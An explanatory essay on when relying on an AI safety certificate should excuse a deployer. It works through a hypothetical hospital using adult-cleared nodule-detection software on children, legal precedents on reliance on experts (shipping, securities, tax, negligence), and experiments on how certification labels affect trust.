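# When does relying on a safety certificate excuse an AI deployer?

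## What a certificate says, and what it means to be excused

Most organisations that use an AI system did not build it, and few could test it thoroughly on their own. A hospital, a school or a police force buys the system and relies on somebody else's finding that it is safe or accurate enough. When the system harms someone, the organisation cites that finding in its defence, and a court or legislature has to decide how much protection the organisation deserves. Judges have long had to settle the same problem for ship surveyors and company auditors. It is more acute with AI because a system's accuracy can fall a long way when organisations use it on a new group of people.

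Suppose a hospital buys software that marks possible nodules (small lumps) on chest CT scans. A regulator has cleared the software for adults. The hospital also runs it on children, because their scans pass through the same machines and nobody thought to turn the software off for them. A twelve-year-old with a history of cancer comes in for a follow-up scan. The software marks nothing, a busy radiologist is reassured, and a nodule goes unseen for five months. The parents sue, and the hospital cites the regulator's clearance in its defense.

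The hospital in this story is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts the system to use, and the software company is the *developer*. A *certifier* is an outside party that tests or audits the system, and a *certificate* is its formal statement of the result. A regulator's clearance counts as a certificate.

The risk to the child in this fictional hospital is a real one. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which researchers ran adult imaging software on children without adapting it. Nodule detectors that find 68–100% of nodules in adults found 26–68% in children. One commercial product found 39% of the children's nodules on scans with 1 mm slices and 26% on scans with 3 mm slices. Nodule size explains part of this, since the figures rose to 68% and 49% when the researchers left out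 nodules smaller than the product was built to find. But two of the 20 studies found no drop, so a hospital cannot tell from the word "adult" on the label whether a given tool will do worse on children, or by how much.

If the court excuses the hospital, the parents may have nobody left to sue. The developer will say it supplied the software for use on adults, its *intended use*, and the certifier will say it examined the software only for that use.

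### Four things that go by the name of certification

Bogen (2025) pointed out in *Assessing AI* that people often use auditing, evaluation, assurance and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) interchangeably. Policy proposals now range from audits of single uses to outside assessors who work inside AI companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a poorly built system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A deployer can clear up most of this confusion by asking who did the assessment and what they examined.

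A test of the system's performance comes closest to what the hospital needs. The certifier runs the software on cases with known answers and counts the mistakes. The count is specific to the people, setting, software version and software settings in the test, which together make up the *tested conditions*. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that these conditions are "part of the claim itself", so that anyone who drops them is making a different claim.

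Even a good test may include too few people from the groups a deployer cares about. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many test cases a certifier needs. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of the cases where it commits to an answer, and a certifier wants to certify that this rate is below 10%, with at most a 5% risk of doing so wrongly. For a single group of people, 179 cases give the certifier an 80% chance of certifying the system. To certify it for fifty groups at once, the certifier needs 450 cases in each group. If the true error rate is 9%, just under the limit, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407 cases. Few certifiers will pay for that, so a deployer should expect most performance certificates to cover only a few broad groups.

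An audit of procedures concerns the developer as an organisation. The best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001. According to SIST's *Information technology* (2025), the Slovenian edition, it contains requirements for setting up, running and improving an "AI management system". AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says that the standard deals mainly with organisational practices, and the European Union's AI Act with individual systems. The hospital can infer from such an audit that the developer probably keeps records and has somebody in charge of complaints, but not how well the tool detects nodules. A company with admirable procedures can sell a tool that misses most nodules in children, and can disclose this in the manual.

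A regulator's clearance is permission to sell a product for a stated use, though buyers tend to read it as a general verdict on the product. The European certificate for Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial tool that analyzes chest X-rays, covers patients aged 14 and over, according to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025). In the United States, *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* found that only 4.4% of AI devices carried a specific label for patients aged 0 to 17.

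A matching label also doesn't prove that anyone tested the device on matching patients. *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Brewster, Nagy and colleagues, 2024) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires clinical validation for these algorithms. But Laborie and colleagues cite a count of 149 AI devices labeled for children: 28 had validation data that included children, 22 had data from adults only, and for the other 99 there was no information.

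A developer's own declaration is not strictly a certificate, since no third party stands behind it, but buyers encounter it in the same role. It is the normal route under the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, developers follow an "internal control" procedure for seven of the eight areas in the Act's main list of high-risk uses, including hiring and education. The procedure, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, has the developer verify its own quality management and examine its own technical documents. (The Act applies only in part so far. Legislators amended it in 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that October, puts its full effect in 2028.) A declaration is only as reliable as the company that signs it is diligent, but it does give the deployer a written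 promise to which it can later hold the developer.

### Distribution shift

The certifier measured performance on the mix of cases in its test, P. The deployer meets its own mix, Q. Performance on Q may be worse, the same or occasionally better, and nobody can tell which from the measurement alone. Statisticians call a difference between P and Q a *distribution shift*. Even the most rigorous certificates have this limit. The mathematical guarantee that Priye and colleagues analyse holds for fresh cases drawn from the same distribution as the test. Somebody has to give a reason to think that the deployer's setting resembles the test, and *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) names two ways that reason can fail. The inputs may change, or the relationship between inputs and outcomes may change.

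Children's chests are an example of changed cases. In one study in the review by Laborie and colleagues, nodules averaged 5.4 mm across in children and 11.0 mm in adults, and a detector found 95.5% of the nodules in adults but 53.1% of those in children. On X-rays of young children, the software can mistake the shadow of the thymus, a gland that shrinks with age, for an enlarged heart.

A change in the base rate, the share of cases in which the condition is present, is easier to overlook because the detector can work exactly as before. For example, a detector that catches 90% of true cases and correctly clears 95% of the others might be run on 10,000 people.

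| | 20% of cases are true | 1% of cases are true |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms (90% of true cases) | 1,800 | 90 |
| Other cases | 8,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms (5% of other cases) | 400 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1,800 of 2,200, or 82% | 90 of 585, or 15% |

In general, if the detector catches a share *s* of true cases and clears a share *c* of the others, and a share *p* of all cases are true, then the share of alarms that are right is *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)). As *p* shrinks, false alarms come to outnumber correct ones, but a clear result becomes more reliable. At the higher base rate, 200 of the 7,800 people the detector clears are missed cases, compared with 10 of 9,415 at the lower. So a certificate that gives only the 90% and the 95% can be accurate and still leave a deployer badly wrong about how often alarms are right. This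 is likely because certifiers often add extra sick patients to test sets to get enough true cases. In an early independent test of the Lunit tool, 529 of 1,015 X-rays were abnormal.

Agarwal and colleagues ran that tool on 958 X-rays of children aged 2 to 14 at a hospital in Freiburg, all at or below the lower limit of its certified age range. About 21% of the X-rays showed a relevant finding, close to the rate in the left-hand column of the table. Only 175 of the tool's 309 alarms (57%) were correct. This was because the tool cleared only 82% of the children without a finding, compared with 95% for the detector in the table, and not because findings were rare. A deployer who notices too many false alarms may have patients who are less likely to have the disease, patients on whom the software is less accurate, or both, and can't tell which from the alarms alone.

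The Freiburg study also shows how much a tool's results can depend on a software setting. The tool gives each finding a score from 0 to 100 and raises an alarm at 15, the developer's recommended threshold for adults. For the children, the researchers calculated a best threshold of 44.5. At 15, the tool missed 25 of the 200 children with a finding and raised 134 false alarms; at 44.5, it missed 40 and raised about 58. The better threshold depends on how much harm a missed pneumonia does compared with a needless second look. The researchers chose the new threshold on the same X-rays they used to score it, which makes it look a little better than it is. One of them works for Lunit, although according to the paper the company had no part in the design or analysis. A new version of the software makes the same problem worse, because the deployer is then running a product that the certifier may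 never have seen.

Finally, staff may use the output in a way the test did not cover. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, who advocate certification, concede in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) that a test of a model leaves out who uses it, for what purpose and with what oversight. A tool used as a second check does limited damage when it misses something, provided that the radiologist still reads the scan carefully. But if the same tool sets the order in which radiologists read scans, a miss sends the child's scan to the back of the queue. The American College of Radiology warned of this risk in 2022 with regard to tools trained on adults. Staff may also come to trust the system more than its performance warrants, which is known as *overreliance*.

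Strictly, a new threshold or workflow is not a distribution shift, since the cases may be the same as before. This distinction hardly matters to an injured patient, but it matters more to the deployer because some departures from the tested conditions are easy to correct for. A hospital that knows its own base rate can redo the arithmetic in the table. If the inputs have changed in a known way, statisticians can reweight the old test cases to match. But if sick children look different from sick adults, or staff have begun to skip their own reading, no calculation on the old data is enough, and the hospital needs *local validation*, a test on its own cases in its own setting.

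### Fault, and how much a certificate can weigh

How much the clearance helps the hospital in court depends first on the kind of liability. Negligence is liability for carelessness, so the parents must show that the hospital owed the child reasonable care, fell short of it, and caused harm by doing so. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for any harm the rule covers, however careful it was. A certificate is relevant to negligence because checking for one is part of being a careful buyer. It matters much less under strict liability, unless a statute gives it a role or it helps show that the product was not defective. In *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked which kind of liability should govern harm from AI and left the answer to courts, agencies and legislatures.

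Lawmakers can also set the weight of a certificate directly. The most they can grant is immunity, under which the court dismisses the parents' claim without asking how careful the hospital was. An *affirmative defence* can also defeat the whole claim, but the hospital has to raise it and prove every condition attached to it. Under a *rebuttable presumption*, the court assumes the hospital acted with care until the parents prove otherwise, perhaps by producing the label that limits the software to adults. A certificate may also be only relevant evidence, which the judge or jury weighs along with the label, the manual and whatever the radiologists had noticed. Or the law may give it no effect.

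The difference between a defence and a presumption decides cases in which the facts are missing. Suppose the protection applies only to the certified version of the software, and nobody recorded which version was running on the day of the scan. If the certificate gives the hospital a defence, the hospital loses because it cannot prove that the certified version was running, but if the certificate raises a presumption about the version as well as the care, the parents lose because they cannot disprove it.

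Many proposals use the term *safe harbour* for a rule that protects those who meet stated conditions. The term covers immunities, defences and presumptions, which differ in strength. Few commenters to the NTIA discussed safe harbours, and some of those who did doubted that AI companies should have one for the harm their systems cause. The Future Society feared "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to escape liability. Researchers have run experiments to test the assumption behind this fear, that certificates change how companies behave.

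The scope of an immunity can matter more than its strength. An immunity limited to the intended use would not protect our hospital, which used software meant for adults on a child. American wage law denies a defence to employers in almost the same position. Since 1947, an employer who underpaid staff in reliance on an official opinion has been able to plead that opinion as an affirmative defence. The Wage and Hour Division (2014), the federal office that administers the law, describes an employer with a letter stating that his workers are exempt from the wage rules if certain facts hold. One of those facts does not hold, and although the employer honestly thinks it irrelevant, he has no defence because he did not act "in conformity with" the opinion. An employer who applies the reasoning of an opinion about one contract to different work has no defence either.

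### Honest reliance and reasonable reliance

Reliance is honest if the hospital's managers believed that the clearance covered what they were doing. It is reasonable if a careful manager who knew what they knew would have believed it too. Managers can easily be honest but unreasonable, so a rule that requires only honesty rewards those who avoid reading the label.

The wage rules require an employer to have acted in good faith and to have actually relied on the official ruling. The Wage and Hour Division's *Good faith* (2011) defines good faith as honest intention and "no knowledge of circumstances which ought to put him upon inquiry". Such a circumstance is a *warning sign*, or red flag. In one of the division's examples, an employer relies on a ruling based on certain court decisions, and his lawyer tells him that a higher court has overturned them. If he keeps paying as before without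 inquiring further, a court may well hold that he stopped acting in good faith when he heard the news. In another example, an employer knows that two agencies have issued conflicting interpretations and follows the one that saves him money. A court may ask whether he relied on that interpretation or just chose the cheaper one. The reliance requirement also means that an employer who first learns of a helpful letter after his workers have sued can't use it as a defense. Under the same rule, a hospital whose purchasing staff never opened a device's clearance would have trouble showing that it relied on it.

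A related rule is more favourable to buyers, and it is the closest parallel in this body of law to relying on a developer's own declaration. It protects a buyer of goods who has the producer's written assurance that the workers who made them were lawfully employed. According to the text on FindLaw, the assurance is enough if a prudent buyer, acting with diligence, would have had no reason to question it, and the buyer need not seek further assurances up the supply chain. This is sensible, because if every buyer had to repeat every check, assurances would save no work, and small buyers could not do the checks at all.

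But a buyer of shirts can learn very little about the factory by looking at the shirts, whereas a hospital can test the software on last year's scans of children, which its radiologists have already read. The hospital also knows better than the developer or the regulator who its patients are. Even without a test, it has a warning sign, because the clearance it relies on was for adults. Its managers may have been entirely honest, but it is hard to see how they were reasonable in relying on that clearance for children.

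## Shipowners and underwriters who relied on experts

In May 1953 a cargo of ox tongues left Sydney for London on the *Muncaster Castle*, and seawater got into the hold on the way. According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime rulings, earlier that year the ship had completed two surveys by Lloyd's Register, a society that inspects ships and certifies their condition. A firm of ship repairers had opened some valve covers for the surveyors to look inside, and one of its fitters later closed the covers without tightening the nuts properly.

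The shipowner had been careful. It had chosen reputable repairers, and its managers had sent a competent superintendent to oversee them. No prudent owner would have paid someone to watch a skilled fitter tighten nuts. Looking at the nuts or tapping them with a spanner would not have revealed the fault. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal excused the owner, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously held it liable in *Riverstone Meat v Lancashire Shipping* (1961).

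### Care in the work itself

The contract of carriage incorporated the Hague Rules, an international code under which a carrier must "exercise due diligence to make the ship seaworthy". The shipowner read this as a duty to act as a prudent owner would, which included leaving specialist work to specialists. The cargo owners read it as requiring whoever did the work to do it carefully. Lord Radcliffe, one of the five judges, thought it was not easy to choose between these readings on the words alone.

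The Lords based their decision on the history of the rule. Under the older law a shipowner promised outright that the ship was seaworthy. The Hague Rules replaced that with a promise of diligence, using a phrase from an American statute of 1893. Courts had read the phrase as excusing owners for hidden defects that no amount of care would reveal, but not for the carelessness of people they hired. A New York court had explained in 1897 that otherwise any owner could escape responsibility by employing reputable agents. The Lords also had practical reasons, which the CML CMI Database summarises. An owner might give the same repair to its own staff or to an outside firm, and the cargo owner's rights should not depend on which. Also, nobody had suggested a workable way to separate the contractors an owner must answer for from the rest.

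Lawyers call this a *non-delegable duty*, meaning that the person who owes it remains responsible even after giving the work to a competent expert. The Lords saw no difference here between a contractor and a surveyor, so a certifier's carelessness would have been no more of an excuse than a fitter's.

Shipowners thought the rule harsh. *The Court of Appeal re-affirms the law on exercise of due diligence* (2009), an article by the shipowners' insurer Gard, says that many people might find the responsibility "unfairly heavy" and that in practice there was probably not much more an owner could do. British shipowners proposed a reform at a conference in Stockholm in 1963, but it still did not have diplomatic approval thirteen years later, according to Clarke's *Liability for Independent Contractors* (1976).

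The objection would be stronger if liability were a kind of blame. Somebody had to bear the £974. The shipowner had picked the repairers and had a contract with them, while the cargo owners had probably never heard of them. If the law had excused the shipowner, the cargo owners would have had to claim against a stranger, and such claims can fail. In a 1995 House of Lords case (free to read on BAILII), a classification society, the kind of body that surveyed the *Muncaster Castle*, argued that it need not owe cargo owners any duty because the shipowner already owed them a non-delegable one, and it won. A legal system can excuse either the certifier or the shipowner because the other pays, but if it excuses both, the loss stays with whoever suffered it.

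The rule is also limited, because the Lords left standing an earlier decision that a shipowner is not liable for the shipbuilder's careless work. Otherwise the owner would also be liable for the carelessness of the builder's suppliers, and of their suppliers. An owner who takes over a new or second-hand ship must have it inspected with care and skill, and must fix whatever such an inspection would find. A hospital that buys finished software is closer to this position. By analogy, it would not be liable for every mistake the developer made, but it would be liable for failing to inspect the software before using it on patients. A contractor who later changes the alarm threshold for that one hospital is more like the ship repairers. Gard reports legal advice, untested in court when it wrote, that similarly distinguishes work done for a particular vessel from equipment sold from stock to the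 whole industry.

### What later courts did with the rule

The owners' side lost again in 2000 in the case of the *Fjord Wind*, whose engine failed a few hours after the ship left Argentina with a cargo of soya beans. Bearings of the same kind had failed several times over the previous ten years, and although the engine builders came in each time, nobody found the cause. According to Gard, the defendants lost because they had the burden of proving diligence and brought no evidence from the engine builders about their attempts to find the fault. A deployer with the same burden would struggle to meet it if its certifier refused to disclose how it had tested the system.

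The UK Supreme Court's *Alize 1954 and another (Appellants) v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others* (2021) extended the reasoning to a ship's own officers. The container ship *CMA CGM Libra* ran aground while leaving Xiamen in China because the officers who planned the passage had left a warning about uncharted depths off the plan and the chart. The owners argued that they had supplied a competent crew and everything else needed for safe navigation, and that planning a passage was a matter for the master's expertise. The court unanimously rejected this, holding that a carrier must have proper systems for planning, but that having them does not excuse careless planning that makes the ship unseaworthy before it sails. According to the CML CMI Database, the judges compared the officers with specialist ship repairers and cited the 1961 ruling. A deployer that defended itself with an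 audit of its procedures, such as one against ISO/IEC 42001, would make much the same argument as the owners of the *Libra*.

Reliance on experts can still be a defence elsewhere in English law. In 1959, in *Davie v New Merton Board Mills Ltd*, the House of Lords held that an employer was not liable to a worker injured by a defective tool. The employer had a duty to take reasonable care in providing tools, and it had met that duty by buying the tool from a reputable maker. Viscount Simonds, who sat in both cases, approved a statement that employers may assume such tools are "proper for the purposes for which both sides intended them to be used". The rule therefore had a limit much like intended use. In 1969 Parliament reversed the result for injured workers by making employers liable for defects caused by the maker's fault.

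### Audited accounts and warning signs

American securities law takes a middle position. An underwriter, a bank that buys a company's new bonds or shares and resells them to the public, may rely on an auditor until something gives it reason to investigate. *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (Cote, 2004), a ruling by a federal judge in New York, applied this rule to two bond sales by the telecommunications company WorldCom. The company's executives had been hiding its costs. In April 2001, for example, staff moved $771 million of the cost of carrying calls and data out of expenses and into an entry called "prepaid capacity". WorldCom later corrected its accounts by about $76 billion.

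Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes underwriters liable for a material falsehood in the registration statement (the official document for a sale of securities) unless they prove a defence. Investors do not have to prove that the underwriters were careless. The section provides a separate defence for each of two kinds of statement.

For statements made on an expert's authority, such as audited annual accounts, an underwriter must prove that it did not believe they were false and had "no reasonable ground" to believe so. It does not have to investigate them first. For all other statements, it must prove that it investigated reasonably and then believed, on reasonable grounds, that they were true. In both cases, the standard of reasonableness is that of a prudent person managing their own property.

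Which defence applies depends on what the expert did before signing. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited WorldCom's annual accounts, but for the quarterly figures it did only a lighter review and sent the banks "comfort letters". The banks wanted both the audits and the letters to count as expert statements. Cote held that the letters were "important evidence" of diligence but could not establish it alone. Although the same firm signed both, a review leaves out most of the checks that make an audit worth relying on. A deployer makes the same mistake as the banks if it treats a regulator's review of paperwork as a performance test.

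The investors alleged three warning signs in the audited accounts:

| Alleged warning sign | Ruling |
|---|---|
| WorldCom reported much lower line costs, relative to revenue, than its closest competitors, AT&T and Sprint | A jury could find that it called for inquiry |
| The long-distance business was deteriorating, and AT&T and Sprint had written down their networks while WorldCom had not | A jury could find that it called for inquiry |
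| The chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, depended heavily on the share price and had borrowed against his shares | Not a warning sign, because the banks had no reason to think him untrustworthy |

The banks replied that the gap in line costs was public knowledge, that nobody else had alleged fraud, and that only "clear and direct notice" of an accounting problem should count. Cote rejected these arguments. Underwriters are supposed to bring their own expertise to public facts, and a fact can be a warning sign without pointing to fraud, as long as it would shake a prudent person's confidence in the numbers. But under the ruling on Ebbers, a motive to cheat was not enough by itself. A deployer could likewise say that a developer's wish to sell its product is no reason to distrust every certificate.

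The banks had a respectable case. Justice Lewis Powell of the US Supreme Court had written in 1981 that relying on certified accounts is reasonable "almost by definition", and that accountants should pay for their own errors. The banks also warned that they would have to hire second accounting firms to repeat the first one's work. Cote answered that underwriters can make many kinds of inquiry between reading a comfort letter and re-auditing a company. In an earlier case, for example, the underwriters of a software company found a memorandum suggesting that the company had backdated a contract. They demanded an explanation from the auditor, obtained written confirmation of particular contracts and checked the accounting method with other firms. The court upheld their defence, but said it would have failed if they had found the memorandum and done nothing.

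The banks' last argument was that WorldCom had hidden the fraud so well that no investigation would have found it. Cote held that this was irrelevant to whether they had been diligent. An underwriter keeps its defence if it investigates reasonably and finds nothing, but loses it if it doesn't investigate, even if an investigation would have been futile, because nobody can know what it would have found. This is stricter than ordinary negligence, where our hospital could argue that a test on children's scans would not have prevented the injury. The banks settled after this pretrial ruling, so no jury decided whether they had been careful enough.

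### An adviser who knows the facts

US tax law also examines who the expert was and what the client told them. A taxpayer who underpays through negligence owes a penalty of 20% of the underpayment, but can escape it by showing reasonable reliance on professional advice. In *Neonatology Associates* (2000), which Tax Notes, a tax publisher, reproduces, the US Tax Court required the taxpayer to prove three things:

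1. The adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify reliance.
2. The taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information.
3. The taxpayer actually relied, in good faith, on the adviser's judgment.

The taxpayers were doctors and their medical practices, which had bought life insurance through plans that also served as a way to save without paying tax. One practice had paid $9,906 for a year's cover on a doctor's life when the insurance itself cost $1,689.85. The doctors' adviser was an insurance agent with no tax qualification, and most of them knew that he stood to gain from the sale. They said they had also relied on opinion letters from tax lawyers, but they produced no such letter from an independent professional and no credible evidence that any of them had read one. Accountants had prepared their tax returns, but the court held that preparing a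 return does not amount to giving an opinion on every item in it. One doctor had heard reservations from his accountant and decided they were not "major". The taxpayers all lost, and a higher court affirmed the ruling in 2002. The Tax Court was still using the test in *Michael S. Oros v. Commissioner, TC Memo 2012-4* (2012).

The second of the three requirements is the hardest for an AI deployer to meet with a certificate. A tax adviser hears about a client's affairs before giving an opinion on them, whereas a certifier usually tests a product without knowing who will buy it. The hospital in our example never told the regulator that it would run the software on children, so it had no judgment from the regulator on that use to rely on. The first requirement is also difficult, because developers often pay for their own certificates. But the law let underwriters rely on WorldCom's audit even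 though WorldCom paid the auditor. A fee for an honest opinion is easier to defend than the commission on the sale that the doctors' agent stood to receive.

### Meeting a standard is evidence of care

Outside these special regimes, a certificate usually gives a deployer only evidence of care. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, says that a court may consider compliance with a statute as evidence that the defendant was careful, but may still find negligence if a reasonable person would have done more. Courts treat industry custom in much the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, which would have let it receive the storm warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable. Judge Learned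 Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting a precaution.

The rule exists because a standard is usually a minimum, written in advance for ordinary cases. Compliance therefore counts most when the standard was written with the risk that came about in mind and nothing about the situation was unusual. It counts less when the defendant knew of a special danger that the standard did not cover. A deployer working outside the tested conditions is often in this position, however many certificates it holds.

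### When a local test is worth its cost

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand gave the best-known answer to how much more than the standard a careful person must do. The case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Under Hand's formula, someone who omits a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL. Judges seldom have real numbers to put into the formula, but it shows what a certificate can and cannot change.

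Suppose a local test costs $50,000 and would prevent a $2 million harm. The risk of that harm is 1% within the tested conditions and 10% outside them.

| | Within tested conditions | Outside tested conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the test (PL) | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of the test (B) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Does reasonable care require the test? | No | Yes |
| Deployer's expected liability if it skips the test, under negligence | $0 | $200,000 |
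| The same, under immunity | $0 | $0 |

A good certificate is a reason to put the deployer in the first column, though a warning sign casts doubt on that placement. The test becomes worthwhile once P passes 2.5%, since 2.5% of $2 million is $50,000. A deployer unsure which column it is in can still use the formula. If there is a chance *q* that it is outside the tested conditions, its overall risk is 1% + 9% × *q*, which passes 2.5% when *q* is more than one in six. Outside the tested conditions, even an imperfect test is worth its price if it prevents more than a quarter of the expected loss.

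Immunity removes the deployer's legal reason to test in both columns. In the first column this does no harm, because the test costs more than it saves. In the second, the deployer saves $50,000 by skipping the test but leaves the people it might injure with an expected loss of $200,000, a net loss of $150,000. A hospital might still test out of conscience or to protect its reputation, but then testing depends on motives that the law has done nothing to strengthen.

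A deployer makes the same testing choices under strict liability as under negligence. Within the tested conditions, it would rather pay an expected $20,000 in damages than $50,000 for a test, so strict liability does not push it into wasteful testing. Outside those conditions, it would rather test. The difference is that under strict liability the deployer bears the $20,000 instead of the injured person. This partly answers the complaint about the *Muncaster Castle*, because an owner that has already done all it reasonably can does not have to do more, though it does have to pay when something goes wrong.

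A legislature could also grant immunity only within the tested conditions and make the deployer pay for harm outside them. That restores most of the incentive to test, but not all. A deployer with a one-in-five chance of being outside those conditions would expect to pay $40,000 if it skipped the test. It would therefore skip the test, even though the total expected loss from harm inside and outside those conditions is $56,000.

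## Experiments and field studies on what certificates do

A court that gives weight to a certificate assumes that certified systems are safer than others, so a deployer can sensibly check them less, and that people don't relax by more than the certificate justifies. If either assumption is wrong, a legal rule that rewards certificates may add to the harm. Researchers have tested parts of these assumptions, though mostly on patients and consumers rather than on hospital or bank staff.

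### Does a certificate make people check less?

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, asked 340 US patients to imagine that their doctor had recommended an AI smartwatch app that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. The researchers varied eight pieces of information on the app's label, including whether a regulator had approved the app, how accurate it was and whether the patient's own doctor would verify its results.

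The patients took part in two experiments. In one, they looked at 16 pairs of labels and, for each pair, chose the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use. In the other, each patient saw four labels one at a time and rated each on five-point scales. The second experiment is closer to real life, since a patient seldom picks between two devices. It also included a question about whether the patient would seek a second opinion.

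The results below are odds ratios, which compare the odds of a higher rating with and without a piece of information. A ratio of 1 means no effect. The middle column shows each ratio as a percentage, assuming that half the patients would have agreed without hearing of any approval.

| Statement | Label mentions regulatory approval: odds ratio (95% interval) | Share agreeing, if 50% would without it | External instead of internal validation: odds ratio (95% interval) |
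|---|---|---|---|
| I would have doubts about this device | 0.61 (0.48–0.78) | 38% | 1.12 (0.88–1.42) |
| I would seek a second opinion | 0.63 (0.48–0.83) | 39% | 0.80 (0.61–1.03) |
| I would use the device if offered it | 1.73 (1.31–2.30) | 63% | 0.97 (0.74–1.27) |
| I would trust its results | 1.26 (0.98–1.64) | 56% | 1.06 (0.83–1.36) |

So approval made these patients less inclined to check, at least in what they said they would do. It had a weaker effect on whether they would trust the results, and the interval for that effect includes 1. Perhaps approval works more by making another check feel unnecessary than by persuading people that a device is right. But the researchers adjusted these figures for how credible each patient found the label, and approval also raised credibility, so its full effect on trust may be larger than the table shows.

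Checking less can be reasonable. If regulators approve only good devices, a patient who skips the second opinion saves time and money at little risk. The experiment cannot show whether the patients checked too little, because the app was hypothetical and never gave anyone a wrong answer.

The last column matters more for deployers outside the tested conditions. Internal validation tests a system on data from the source that produced it, and external validation tests it on data from elsewhere. External validation therefore gives at least some evidence about distribution shift, which regulatory approval may not. In the single-label experiment, external validation had no significant effect on any of the four answers. When patients compared labels in pairs, it raised the chance that they would trust a device by 2.8 percentage points and accept it by 3.6, while regulatory approval raised those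 chances by 19.3 and 13.3 points.

This comparison slightly disadvantages external validation, because patients who saw a label without approval read nothing about regulators, whereas those who saw a label with internal validation still read that somebody had tested the device. Zhu and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "tested and evaluated" reassured people whichever kind of test was described. That explanation is plausible, and it is worrying if purchasing managers read labels in the same way.

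In the paired choices, approval raised trust more among patients who were good at reading health information (25 points) than among the others (14 points). Of the whole sample, 78% held at least a bachelor's degree.

### An experiment with a robo-advisor

A German experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to an online bank's adviser. One group read about a robo-advisor (software that invests a client's money) but was told nothing about its quality. A second read that TÜV, a German body best known for inspecting cars, had certified it. A third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed the software worked correctly. The fourth group had a human adviser.

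| | No assurance | Certificate | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Mean investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The certificate and the proof left trust almost unchanged, although people who read about the proof felt that they understood the robo-advisor better. The robo-advisor's reported returns affected trust much more. Half the participants read that it had gained 10% a year and the other half that it had lost 3% a year, and trust differed greatly between the two groups, even though the text attributed the outcome partly to the market.

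The study does not rule out a modest effect on behaviour. The amounts participants invested varied so widely that the certificate could have lowered the average investment by about €5,000 or raised it by about €10,000. The money was also imaginary, so nobody could lose any by trusting the wrong adviser.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Zhu and colleagues also found no clear effect when they asked people, after a single label, whether they would trust the results. Their significant effects were on doubt, second opinions and use, and Tausch and colleagues did not ask about checking. The certificates also differed. The German participants read that certification showed the robo-advisor met standards and followed appropriate processes, but that "this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". Most certificates do not state their limits so frankly. The missing effect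 may partly reflect people correctly declining to treat an audit of procedures as evidence of good investments.

### What people read into a seal

Who issued the certificate also seems to matter. An earlier experiment, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, but that trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted assurance through mathematical verification, although they understood seals for it the least. For *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI. They said their trust in a label depended heavily on the issuer's credibility. One compared the label to the one on a washing machine and called it "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". They disagreed about whether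 developers should be allowed to label their own products.

Other researchers have found larger effects. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, reported that labels raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. In interviews, labels eased people's worries about their data more than their worries about whether the system worked. Changing only the wording has less effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), people thought a car's AI was easier to use and better intentioned when it was called "trustworthy" instead of "reliable", but no less to blame when something went wrong.

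Research on shopping websites, which have carried trust seals since the 1990s, is just as mixed. Tausch and colleagues describe a "trust tipping point" that might reconcile the findings. Under this idea, a seal helps a website that people doubt but adds nothing once they trust it. If the same holds for AI, a certificate will do little for a well-known company's product and much more for an unknown company's, because buyers have less experience with that company.

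An older study they cite bears more directly on reliance outside the tested conditions. In 1999 Houston and Taylor studied WebTrust, a seal by which accountants vouched for an online shop's business and security practices. Consumers who saw the seal expected better products, even though the accountants had not examined the products. A hospital makes the same kind of error when it treats a clearance for adults as a clearance for everyone. If ordinary readers predictably make this error, the certifier could prevent some of it by stating what it did not test.

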